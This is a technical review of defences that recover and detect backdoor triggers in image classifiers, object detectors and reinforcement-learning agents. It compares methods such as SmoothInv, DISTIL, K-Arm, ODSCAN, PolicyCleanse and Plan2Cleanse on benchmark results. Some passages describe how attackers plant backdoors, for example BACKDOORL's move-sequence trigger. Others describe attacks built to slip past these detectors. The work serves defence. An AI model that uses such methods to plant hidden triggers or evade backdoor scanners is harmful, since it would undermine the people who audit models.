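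Averaging over noisy copies of the model can change which candidate trigger the search selects. In an invented example, a speckle of exact pixel values gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.99 on the original model, and a yellowish square gives it 0.95. The search selects the speckle because its loss is lower, 0.01 against 0.05. With noise added, the speckle keeps its 0.99 in only 2 of the 40 copies and gives 0.01 in the rest, for an average of 0.06. The square keeps its 0.95 in 36 copies and gives 0.05 in the other four, for an average of 0.86. The losses are now 2.8 and 0.15, so the search selects the square.

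The method relies on the planted trigger surviving the noise. In one ImageNet model with a nine-pixel trigger, noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the pixel range lowered the trigger's attack success rate only from 99.3% to 94.9%.

Sun and Kolter tested four backdoored models, giving every method one clean image and the correct target class. The table shows how often the recovered triggers worked, averaged over ten starting images.

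| Search | TrojAI model, polygon | ImageNet, 30 by 30 square | ImageNet, nine pixels | ImageNet, one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own trigger | 100% | 54% | 99.3% | 79.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| TopoTrigger | 28.4% | 22% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Mask-free search | 10.8% | 24% | 30.8% | 43.2% |
| SmoothInv's search without smoothing | 36% | 54% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| SmoothInv | 88% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

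Smoothing makes a large difference on the two bigger triggers. On the two tiny ones, the same search without smoothing already reached about 84%, so the simpler search accounts for much of the success there. The other three methods normally use many images, so these results don't show how they would compare if they had their usual number.

The recovered patterns also resembled the attackers' triggers in some ways. For the TrojAI model, the search put a concentrated green region on the foreground object, where the attacker had put a green polygon. For the two tiny triggers, it put high-contrast pixels in the correct corner. On the nine-pixel model, the search also worked from a blank white or black image, with an ASR of 100%.

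SmoothInv searches for a trigger using one image, but it needs other images to choose its settings and identify the target class. For each starting image, Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of noise level and budget and kept the one with the highest ASR on other images. They identified the target class by checking which class's perturbation transferred to those images. They tested no clean models and left detection to later work, so their results don't show how often SmoothInv would mistake a clean model for a backdoored one.

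Mirzaei and colleagues later compared SmoothInv and DISTIL as detectors. Over six rounds of TrojAI classifiers, SmoothInv averaged about 68, Neural Cleanse 64 and DISTIL 81.5. Smoothing may help less with detection than with recovery because natural features, such as antlers, can also survive noise.

SmoothInv is limited to patches, as Sun and Kolter acknowledge. It also depends on informative gradients, and some attacks, including one in *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), are designed to weaken gradient-based inversion.

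### Can a generator produce a trigger that its training data lacked?

Sun and Kolter chose direct optimisation partly because they saw two problems with generators. In the conference version of their paper, they argue that the defender would have to train a separate generator for each suspect model, usually without that model's training set. They also argue that a pretrained generator can't be expected to produce backdoored images, because its training data contained none.

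The objection about separate training applies to a generator that learns from example images, but DeepInspect and MESA train their generators on the suspect model's responses. A direct search also has to start again for every model, so on this point the two approaches differ only in how much computation they need.

The objection to pretrained generators is more serious, and SmoothInv provides some evidence for it. Sun and Kolter tried a version in which a pretrained diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before the suspect model classifies it. The recovered triggers worked less often on all four models. On the TrojAI model, for example, their ASR fell from 88% to 72%. Sun and Kolter also planted a 10 by 10 patch of random noise as a trigger, and the diffusion model removed it so thoroughly that its ASR fell to zero. Without the diffusion model, and with a larger budget, SmoothInv recovered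 patterns that worked 91% of the time.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, tested the objection more directly, though for a different purpose. Like DeepInspect, their method extracts substitute images from the suspect model for use in repairing it. It searches the latent space of a pretrained GAN (the random vectors that the generator turns into pictures) rather than adjusting pixels. It looks for a vector whose picture is realistic and for which the suspect model's prediction is confident and stable. The researchers hoped not to find triggers, because retraining on target-class images that contained the trigger would strengthen the backdoor.

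Researchers backdoored traffic-sign classifiers with several attacks, including a visible square and a slight warp, and rebuilt 100 images per class. A separate classifier, which had recognised triggers perfectly on held-out images, found none in the rebuilt ones. It still found none when the researchers adjusted the vectors to match copies of the images with the trigger added. This is strong evidence, but it has one weakness, which is that the search minimised the average error over all pixels, and a small or faint trigger adds very little to that average.

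Putting triggers in the GAN's training data barely helped. No trigger appeared when 1% or 2% of that data was poisoned. When half of it was poisoned, the classifier detected triggers in only 2% of the rebuilt images.

Chen and colleagues explain the result by treating GAN training as a game between generator and discriminator. Suppose a generator trained on clean road signs sometimes produced a sign with a yellow square. No real example has one, so the discriminator could learn to reject those images, and the generator would then improve by no longer producing them. Therefore, a generator that produces backdoored images with non-negligible probability can't be at equilibrium with the discriminator, since at equilibrium neither can improve by changing alone.

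That shows only that such images are rare. To show that no vector produces one, the argument needs two assumptions:

- A small change to the vector causes only a limited change to the picture.
- Vectors beyond a certain length produce meaningless pictures.

If some vector did produce a recognisable sign with a trigger, it would have to be short enough for the generator's random draws to fall near it. Nearby vectors would produce similar pictures, so the generator would produce such pictures with positive probability.

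The experiments are more convincing than the theory, which has a gap, at least in the informal version of the theorem. A picture's probability can be positive but far too small to affect the discriminator, and a search that chooses its own vector could reach that picture no matter how rarely random draws produce it. GAN training also may not reach an exact equilibrium in practice.

DISTIL seems to contradict this finding. It uses a pretrained diffusion model, yet Mirzaei and colleagues show patterns from five rounds of TrojAI that they describe as closely matching the real triggers. They compare the patterns visually, which is a looser test than using a classifier trained to detect the trigger. The two set-ups also differ in ways that could explain most of the disagreement.

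The main difference is what the generator has to produce. Chen and colleagues needed whole road signs, so a trigger could appear only as part of a sign, and the GAN's training data contained no signs with triggers. DISTIL generates only the trigger, then adds it to other images. A coloured polygon on its own is a fairly ordinary image, especially for a general-purpose image generator rather than one trained only on traffic signs.

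The GAN search can return only pictures that its generator produces from some vector, whereas DISTIL adds the suspect model's gradient to the picture at each step, which can push it away from anything the diffusion model would normally generate. This makes unfamiliar triggers easier to reach, but probably adversarial noise too, so DISTIL needs its final check on held-out images. Chen and colleagues also reward a stable, realistic example of a class, while DISTIL rewards any change that moves the model's answer from one class to another.

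The 2022 result is therefore good evidence that a generator of complete, realistic scenes won't reveal a trigger by accident, but much weaker evidence about a generator that produces candidate triggers separately.

### Can people name the trigger?

A recovered pattern that a person can recognise as a fork is unlikely to be mere static. In the survey from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, which used ten images per trigger from each method, the averages by type of trigger show where pretrained generators helped. (Guessing would give 12.5%.)

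| Method | Patches | Everyday objects | Styles | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR (direct) | 20% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch (direct) | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Small network that computes colour from position | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| Frozen pretrained generator | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| Pretrained generator, trained further | 42% | 71% | 13% | 42% |

The adversarial-patch method optimises pixels directly while varying the patch's position and the image beneath it. On planted patches, such as a smiley face or a green star, people did about as well with its images as with the generators'. The generators' advantage comes almost entirely from everyday objects, which a model trained on photographs can produce. This also fits the explanation for DISTIL's results, because here too the generator only had to produce an object to paste into other images.

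Four triggers per type is a small sample, and the results vary widely within a type. For the fork, 90% of people chose correctly with the direct adversarial patches, but only 1% did with those from the further-trained generator. For the apple, the figures were 1% and 96%.

The everyday objects also show a problem with judging candidates by ASR. The model answered "cicada" for only 31% of the test images that contained a fork, and none of the four objects had an ASR above 43%. A search that requires 99%, as Neural Cleanse does, would reject the real trigger and keep looking for something stronger.

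Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report other teams' results on the same model in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The model contained four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret, and the teams could use any method to name them.

| Entry | Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Pretrained generator, trained further | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
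| TextCAVs | Ranks written concepts, makes no images | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Direct pixel optimisation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Direct search, then a diffusion model | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Picks natural pictures that resemble generated patches | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The direct method missed only one trigger, so its images clearly contained useful information, but they were less useful to other people. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks RFLA-Gen2 first, FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation last on the 12 known triggers. Prototype Generation deliberately used a weak prior, because a strong one can produce images that look sensible without showing what the model has learned. That is a reasonable concern about any generator, even one whose images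 score highly for recognisability.

Some of the wrong guesses were related to the target class. The carrot trigger made the model classify images as "drum", and two teams guessed a barrel and a basket, which have much the same shape as a drum. The potted plant trigger made it classify images as "punching bag", and one team guessed boxing gloves. These teams had probably found ordinary features of the target class rather than static, and a pretrained prior does nothing to exclude such features.

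Both entries that named all four triggers compared the suspect model with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for concepts that affected the suspect model but not an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and RFLA-Gen2 used differences between the two models' predictions. With only four triggers, a score of four is not reliably better than a score of three. Still, RFLA-Gen2 used a generator and TextCAVs made no images, so the comparison with a clean model may have mattered more than how the candidates were produced.

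## How each route holds up when the type of attack changes

A search that reliably finds a yellow square may fail on a trigger with no fixed shape or position. Five families of attack matter most for the comparison:

- A fixed-patch attack pastes the same small pattern onto every image.
- A blended attack mixes a faint picture or noise pattern into the whole image.
- A warp bends the whole image slightly.
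- An input-dependent attack computes a new trigger for every image.
- A one-source-class attack works only on images from one class, such as stop signs.

An attacker can combine a one-source-class attack with any of the others, because it restricts only which images the trigger affects, not what the trigger looks like.

### Eleven attacks on image classifiers

Mirzaei and colleagues compared DISTIL, which steers a pretrained image generator, with eleven other methods. They used models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. The models covered eleven attacks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, a 43-class set of traffic signs, and Tiny ImageNet. BackdoorBench had only one clean model per architecture, so they also tested 100 other clean models. The table gives detection accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for five of the methods.

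| Attack | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 76.4 | 75.7 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 94.9 |
| Trojan Attack | Patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 52.5 | 82.7 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 86.1 |
| Label-consistent | Patch on images that keep their correct label | 62.8 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Blended | Faint picture or noise over the image | 65.2 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
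| SIG | Faint stripes over the image | 52.0 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 81.9 | 92.8 |
| LF | Smooth, low-frequency noise | 68.3 | 63.2 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 91.0 |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 63.7 | 56.1 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 62.5 | 55.4 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 88.7 |
| IAD | Different pattern for each image | 58.1 | 58.1 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| LIRA | Faint change computed for each image | 54.9 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 90.6 |
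| SSBA | Faint code hidden in each image | 66.1 | 57.3 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 90.3 |
| **Average** | | **62.0** | **63.7** | **71.0** | **82.2** | **90.4** |

DISTIL's worst result, 84.4% on warps, is better than the best result of Neural Cleanse, K-Arm or UNICORN. Its lead over Neural Cleanse is smallest on the plain patch (18.5 points) and largest on the stripes (40.8 points), as expected if the penalty on mask size limits Neural Cleanse. But Neural Cleanse also does worse on Trojan Attack, which uses a patch, than on warps, so the shape of the trigger can't fully explain these results.

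DISTIL has the highest score in 25 of the 33 combinations of attack and dataset. BTI-DBF, which trains a generator to leave the model's normal features unchanged, beats it on label-consistent attacks in all three datasets and on warping attacks in two.

UNICORN's results are more surprising. SmoothInv has a higher average on CIFAR-10 (74.7%) and does better even on warps (68.9%), although UNICORN's learned transformation can express filters and warps while SmoothInv is limited to patches. DISTIL's fixed picture can't reproduce a warp either, but the table reports only detection accuracy, which doesn't require a faithful trigger. TRODO, which doesn't recover a trigger, averages 81.0%, close behind BTI-DBF.

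Mirzaei and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, so we can't be sure how well each was tuned. Some of the scores are also oddly similar. For every one of the eleven attacks, UNICORN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within half a point of its accuracy on traffic signs, and SmoothInv's is within 0.8 points, although the datasets have 10 and 43 classes. DISTIL's scores differ by up to 4.7 points. Separately trained models wouldn't normally agree so closely, so someone should rerun these baselines before anyone relies on small differences between them.

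Identifying the target class is a stricter test. On traffic signs, DISTIL identified it correctly for about 73% of backdoored models, BTI-DBF for 65% and Neural Cleanse for 42%. BTI-DBF's developers had reported at least 98% for each of six attacks on CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign task is harder because it has more classes, but the difference is large. The traffic-sign figures for individual attacks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 models per attack, so a single model could account for a 5-point difference.

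Retraining a model with the recovered triggers to remove its backdoor gives some indirect evidence about those triggers. The methods differed sharply on BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image. After retraining with triggers from Neural Cleanse, the mask-free search, TopoTrigger, SmoothInv or UNICORN, the attacker's trigger still worked on 81% to 98% of images. With triggers from BTI-DBF it worked on 12.4%, and with those from DISTIL on 9.0%. When the attacker's trigger was a warp, all seven methods reduced its success rate to between 9% and 20%.

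DISTIL's trigger is a fixed picture too, so these results don't show that a fixed pattern can't stand in for a change of colours. The comparison also lacks a control in which the model is retrained without any recovered trigger. Sun and colleagues report in *Isolate Trigger* that, once the defender knows the target class, retraining with random images as triggers cuts the attack success rate to below 30%. Success against warps may therefore owe little to the recovered triggers. BppAttack is better evidence because the choice of trigger clearly made a difference there.

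### Six rounds of TrojAI

The direct route does much better on TrojAI's models. In the same study by Mirzaei and colleagues, K-Arm beat DISTIL in Rounds 0, 1 and 3 but lost by almost 19 points in Round 11.

| Round | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1 | 91.3 | 72.4 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| 1 | 72.1 | 90.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 76.4 | 58.4 | 68.6 | 79.5 |
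| 3 | 61.4 | 82.0 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| 11 | 52.9 | 61.7 | 48.6 | 54.3 | 80.4 |

K-Arm and DISTIL are almost level, averaging 80.1% and 81.5% over the six rounds. Round 0 deserves little weight. NIST, the US standards agency that built TrojAI's models, describes it in *Challenge Round 0 (Dry Run) Test Dataset* (2020) as a test of the infrastructure and warns researchers not to use it. DISTIL is still weak on the early models without Round 0, though, because Round 1 gives nearly the same result.

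The later rounds changed several things at once:

- Round 1 was simple. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes models that sort invented traffic signs into five classes, with a polygon of a single colour on the sign as the trigger.
- Round 2 had between 5 and 25 classes, more than 20 architectures and a second kind of trigger, the photo filter. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, a trigger could affect one class, two classes or all of them.
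- Round 3 kept this design and added adversarial training, as NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* explains. In adversarial training, the developer computes perturbations that fool the model and trains it to resist them.
- Round 4 allowed several triggers in one model. TrojAI (2020), in *Round4 Is Now Live*, also announced that triggers could now have conditions, so that a polygon might work only in a certain place or colour.
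- Round 11 had up to about 130 classes and as many as four triggers per model. NIST's *image-classification-sep2022* adds that a trigger could require a certain texture, and that training included many more images in which a trigger appeared in the wrong form and had no effect. One of the three architectures was a vision transformer, a newer design than the others.

Trigger type alone can't explain why K-Arm does so well on the early TrojAI rounds. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute DISTIL's smaller advantage on TrojAI to the benchmark's triggers, most of which are patches like those of BadNets. But on BackdoorBench's BadNets models, which have the same broad type of trigger, the ranking reverses, with K-Arm scoring 75.7% and DISTIL 94.9%. K-Arm's developers were competing in TrojAI, and their method may suit its models, which take larger images than CIFAR-10 classifiers do and, in Round 1,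 have only five classes to search.

DISTIL's results on these rounds also depend on its tuning for TrojAI. With fixed settings, it scores 80.6, 76.4, 72.8, 74.1 and 78.0 on Rounds 0 to 4, and K-Arm beats it on all five. DISTIL still beats K-Arm only on Round 11, by 73.3 to 61.7.

Natural backdoors may partly explain why K-Arm did worse in Round 2 and recovered in Round 3. Reese and colleagues explain that these backdoors are common in models without adversarial training, including those of Round 2. They describe Ex-Ray, a remedy for the resulting false alarms. It compares the features that a recovered trigger changes with the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes, and if the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%.

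However, K-Arm is the only one of the twelve methods that improved in Round 3. If adversarial training had made detection easier in general, the others should have improved too.

The fall in Round 11 is harder to explain. The larger number of classes could contribute, because five classes make 20 ordered pairs of source and target while 130 make 16,770, and a search that tests only some pairs could easily miss the right one. But the faster version of DISTIL tries only one source class for each target and still scores 75.6% on Round 11. If most of these triggers affect a single source class, that version must usually be testing the wrong pair, so it is probably detecting a more general sign of tampering than the exact trigger.

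Reese and colleagues analysed 96 successful detectors from Round 11, and their results don't support the obvious explanations either. Neither the number of triggers nor their particular configuration changed accuracy by more than about 2%. Accuracy was lower on models with fewer than 15 classes (76.2%) than on the rest (86.9%). Photo filters were easier to detect than polygons, and accuracy on backdoored models fell by more than 20% when no filter was present. These detectors came from six teams, some of which analysed the model's weights instead of searching for triggers, so the results don't directly show what went wrong for K-Arm. Given these results, though, it is risky to blame the conditions or the class count without a test that changes one of them at a time.

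BTI-DBF came second on BackdoorBench but drops from 82.5% in Round 0 to little better than guessing in Round 11. This decline is easier to explain, because BTI-DBF takes the suspect model's most common answer as the target, and a trigger that affects only one class out of 130 would have little effect on that answer. Neural Cleanse has a similar weakness when it averages its loss over all the other classes.

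### What the TrojAI teams achieved themselves

The teams that developed K-Arm and TopoTrigger, at Purdue University and the research institute SRI International, also entered trigger-inversion methods in TrojAI. NIST tested the entries on hidden models, which makes these results more independent than a comparison run by a rival's developers. The next table sets the ROC-AUC of the teams' entries, as Reese and colleagues report it, beside the scores that Mirzaei and colleagues obtained. (ROC-AUC is multiplied by 100 here.)

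| Round | K-Arm in the DISTIL comparison | Purdue's entry | TopoTrigger in the DISTIL comparison | SRI's entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 91 | 65.1 | none listed |
| 2 | 76.4 | 91 | 62.6 | 88 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 92 | 61.7 | 91 |
| 4 | 79.3 | 90 | 55.4 | 93 |
| 11 | 61.7 | none listed | 53.6 | 86 |

Purdue's results hardly change over the first four rounds, and SRI's entry in Round 11 scored higher than DISTIL's 80.4. The entries may have contained more than K-Arm or TopoTrigger alone, and the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable because Mirzaei and colleagues describe theirs as accuracy. The gap of almost 38 points in Round 4 still matters despite these caveats.

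Much of TopoTrigger's accuracy probably comes from labelled examples. To decide whether a recovered trigger is suspicious, it passes features such as the trigger's shape, colour and success rate to a second network instead of applying a fixed rule. That network has learned from other models that NIST labelled as clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rises by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models. The teams had hundreds of them for each round, so the lower scores may be closer to what a defender without such a collection would get.

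Reese and colleagues also acknowledge that trigger inversion tends to rely on the trigger being consistent and having a small effect on the model's internal features. It can have trouble when several triggers share a target class or when a trigger closely resembles ordinary data. These limits apply to the search problem itself, so using a generator doesn't automatically remove them.

### Object detectors

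The direct route wins most clearly on object detectors. A backdoor can make a detector mislabel an object, misplace its bounding box or miss the object. Mirzaei and colleagues tested all twelve methods on the detectors from TrojAI's Round 10. DISTIL scored highest at 63.7%, followed by TopoTrigger at 54.3%. Neural Cleanse scored 51.1% and the mask-free search 37.0%.

The comparison didn't include ODSCAN, a direct method the Purdue team designed for object detectors. Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN reached a ROC-AUC of 0.951 in the same round.

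ODSCAN first selects a few pairs of classes that look suspicious, such as "cat" and "dog". It pastes a candidate trigger on or around a cat and tries to make the detector label every box it considers as "dog". After a few steps, it continues with only the boxes where the detector's confidence in "dog" stands out. The trigger can change shape during the search but must remain a polygon. This restriction suits object detectors because attackers usually need a trigger they can stick on a real object, and they can't easily apply a filter to an entire street.

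The trigger's shape matters because some attackers train the model to respond only to one exact pattern, so an approximate trigger works less often. ODSCAN's recovered triggers often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, and ordinary adversarial patches can succeed more than 50% of the time on clean detectors, so ODSCAN also checks how confident the detector is in each altered box.

In its developers' own tests on 594 object detectors, ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners they had adapted from image classification. In Round 13, which had more varied datasets and architectures, ODSCAN ranked first on the leaderboard with a ROC-AUC of 0.926, far ahead of the second-best entry. A pretrained generator seems to help when the defender knows little about the trigger, but a direct search with the right assumptions did much better here.

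### Generators trained for one model

DISTIL's comparison leaves out GangSweep and MESA, the two generators that a defender trains separately for each suspect model. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces to compare both with a version of Neural Cleanse that uses the tanh formula from the mask-free search. The table shows the share of backdoored classes that each method found.

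| Model | Trigger | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Patch | 99% | 99% | 38% |
| Digits | Stripes over the image | 78% | 11% | 50% |
| Digits | Two patches with different targets | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| Traffic signs | Patch | 80% | 70% | 19% |
| Traffic signs | Stripes over the image | 81% | 10% | 19% |
| Faces | Coloured square overlapping the face | 56% | 95% | 50% |
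| Faces | A smile | 62% | 72% | 60% |

GangSweep does far better on stripes, while Neural Cleanse does better on faces. The coloured square comes from CASSOCK, an attack designed to work only on chosen source classes. Neural Cleanse's 95% on it is surprisingly good, because the method normally averages over all source classes.

Accuracy alone would not show most of this. On traffic signs with stripes, Neural Cleanse finds only a tenth of the backdoored classes, but its accuracy is 0.95 because most classes are clean and it correctly leaves them alone. GangSweep finds 78% of the backdoored classes on digits with stripes, but it must also be flagging many clean ones, because its accuracy is only 0.53. The trigger it recovers there works on just 6% of images. Its result on traffic signs with stripes is much more convincing, with an accuracy of 0.94 and a trigger that works on 81% of images.

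In Sun and colleagues' tests, MESA does badly even on single patches, the case it was designed for. Qiao and colleagues had more success with it, but in their tests the defender knew the trigger's size in advance. Sun and colleagues also combined MESA with a later repair method, so their results may reflect this adaptation more than the original.

All these figures need some caution, because Sun and colleagues tested rivals to their own method on only a few models. Most of those models have a single target class, so values such as 38% are presumably averages over images or pairs of classes.

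The paper's own method combines the two routes. It trains a generative network on an image and its correct class, then reverses the network's output to push the image away from that class. The defender watches which class the model moves to instead of choosing a target. A mask limits the search to areas where the suspect model is more sensitive than a clean model trained on the defender's data. This method found between 83% and 99% of the backdoored classes in every row of the table, with its lowest result on the striped traffic signs. The mask needs the most data, because the defender must have enough clean images to train a second model for the same task.

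## Trained agents: a learned probing policy or tree search

Every trigger described so far has been part of a single input, such as a patch on one image. A trained agent, such as a program that plays a game or controls a robot, receives a stream of inputs and makes a long series of decisions. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. A backdoor in an agent can respond to a patch on its screen, but also to the way another player moves.

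### A trigger made of moves

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors that respond to an opponent's moves. They used two-player games between simulated robots, either four-legged "ants" with 8 joints or humanoids with 17. In one game, Run to Goal, the robots face each other and race to opposite finish lines.

The attacker needs two policies, which here are neural networks that turn what an agent observes into an action. One policy plays to win. The attacker trains the other to lose as fast as possible by reversing the sign of the reward and adding a penalty for every time step. The attacker then records many games in which the victim plays to win until the opponent makes the trigger moves, then plays to lose, and trains a single network to imitate the victim in these recordings. The recordings don't label the trigger, so the network has to recognise it from what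 the victim observes.

The network also needs a memory, because the trigger is brief and the victim has to keep losing after it ends. Wang and colleagues used standing still as the trigger because it looks innocuous. In Run to Goal with ants, the victim won 49.9% of games without the trigger and 23.8% with it. Across four games, the trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Longer triggers usually worked better. With ants, the victim won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger and 5% after a 100-step trigger.

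These triggers are hard to recover even though they have fewer unknowns than image triggers. Ten moves by a humanoid amount to 170 numbers and forty moves by an ant to 320, compared with 4,096 for a mask and pattern on a small image. But the defender doesn't know how many moves the trigger has, and its effect takes time to appear. Even the policy trained to lose quickly needed about 54 steps to lose Run to Goal as a humanoid and 223 as an ant. The opponent's moves also affect the victim only through the game's physics, so even a defender who can read the victim's weights usually has no gradient from the victim's failure back to those moves.

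### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a second agent to play against the suspect agent and make it fail. This probing policy is a trigger generator that outputs a series of moves. The suspect agent stays fixed during training, and the defender doesn't need its weights.

Each training game has two phases. In the performing phase, the probing agent makes $N$ moves, 10 for humanoids and 40 for ants. After each move, it receives the suspect agent's reward with the sign reversed. In the observing phase, it stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards. If the suspect agent does abnormally badly, the probing policy receives a bonus of 1,000, and otherwise it receives a penalty of 1,000. Training therefore maximises

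$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}-\gamma^{t}R_t\;+\;\gamma^{N}B,$$

where $R_t$ is the suspect agent's reward at step $t$, $B$ is the bonus or penalty, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

For humanoids, "abnormally badly" means falling over. For ants, Guo and colleagues compare the suspect agent's total with its totals in 500 games against a motionless opponent. They use the same kind of median-based outlier test as Neural Cleanse, with a cutoff of 4 instead of 2. The observing phase is necessary because a backdoored agent doesn't collapse immediately. Detection accuracy rose as they lengthened this phase, peaking at 50 steps.

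The probing policy learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO makes moves that led to higher totals more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. It needs gradients of the probing network but not of the suspect agent. For a humanoid, the probing network has about 29,500 weights but outputs only 170 numbers in one game.

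Whether a backdoor activates can depend on the starting positions. Guo and colleagues therefore train a separate probing policy for each of several random seeds, which fix the chance events in a game. They call the agent backdoored if any of these policies finds a trigger. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game. Three seeds were enough to catch every backdoored agent, while a single seed caught about 80% in three of the games. The method flagged no clean agents. A thousand rounds of training were usually enough to find a trigger and took two to three hours.

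An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can train the victim to lose slowly, so that its rewards look normal during the observing phase. Guo and colleagues built such an attack, which escaped detection in all four games. But it also weakened the backdoor considerably, and victims took 14% to 59% longer to fail.

### Plan2Cleanse: searching move by move

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, do without a probing network. They treat the opponent's moves $a_1,\dots,a_T$ as the unknowns and look for the sequence that costs the suspect agent the most reward:

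$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(-R_t)\Big].$$

This is direct optimisation without gradients. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, as many game-playing programs do. The search builds a tree in which each branch is a possible move, estimates a branch's value by simulating play from there, and runs more simulations on the branches that look promising.

A chess program can list its legal moves, but a robot's joint can apply any force within a range, so the search has to choose which forces to try. With a fixed probability, it draws a new move from the whole range. Otherwise, it draws from the region that lies closer to the best move so far than to any other move it has tried. (Mathematicians call this region a Voronoi cell.)

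Suppose a move is a single number between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the opponent pushes, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The search has tried two opening pushes. The suspect agent lost 1 point in total after a push of 0.2 and 4 points after a push of 0.8.

1. In the first round, the search samples near the best push, 0.8. The halfway point between the two pushes is 0.5, so it draws from the range 0.5 to 1 and gets 0.6. In the simulator, this push costs the suspect agent 1 point at once and 6 points in the play that follows. Its value is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which makes it the new best push. The region around it runs from 0.4 to 0.7, so the next opening push drawn near the best one will come from a narrower range.
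2. In the second round, the search follows the push of 0.6 and adds a second move. It hasn't tried any second moves here, so it draws from the whole range and gets 0.3. This costs the suspect agent 2 points at once and 10 afterwards, for a value of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The search then updates the opening push to 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9.

The update in the second round follows the max-backup rule:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow -R_t+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

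where $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimated value of making move $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. If the next second move were worth only 2, the opening push would keep its value of 10.9. With an average over the two second moves, its value would fall to 1 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.85. The maximum suits a search for triggers because the right opening is valuable even if nearly every continuation fails.

The disadvantage of using the maximum is that if the suspect agent fails once by chance, the moves that came before keep their high score. Chen and colleagues therefore replay each candidate to check that it reliably makes the agent fail.

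### The two methods compared

Chen and colleagues ran both methods on Run to Goal and on a simulated mobile-phone network. In the network, the suspect agent assigns phones to base stations and sets the transmission power, and the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from a malicious phone. The table gives the share of 500 random seeds for which each method found at least one trigger within 1,000 games.

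| Search | Ant | Humanoid | Network, easily activated | Network, sometimes activated | Network, rarely activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.586 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| PolicyCleanse | 0.595 | 0.609 | 0.949 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.735 |

The methods perform equally well on backdoors that are easy to activate, but the tree search does increasingly better as activation becomes rarer. This is probably because PPO learns from differences in reward, so the probing policy has little to learn from when hardly any game activates the backdoor, whereas the tree search can build on a single success.

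Both methods look less effective in the Ant column, where random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse. Training a network therefore gained almost nothing there within 1,000 games. Chen and colleagues suggest that ants have a limited range of motion, which makes it easier to find a trigger by accident. Their cutoff for an ant trigger is about four standard deviations above the typical result of a random sequence. If those results followed a normal curve, only about 3% of random searches would pass by luck. Random moves therefore probably do activate these backdoors, especially since Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents.

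Chen and colleagues, who developed the newer method, ran this comparison, but there is no obvious sign that they handicapped PolicyCleanse. PolicyCleanse originally reached about 80% on humanoids with 3,000 games per seed. Chen and colleagues allowed it 1,000 and say that the 60.9% they measured fits the original learning curve, so some of the gap reflects the smaller budget.

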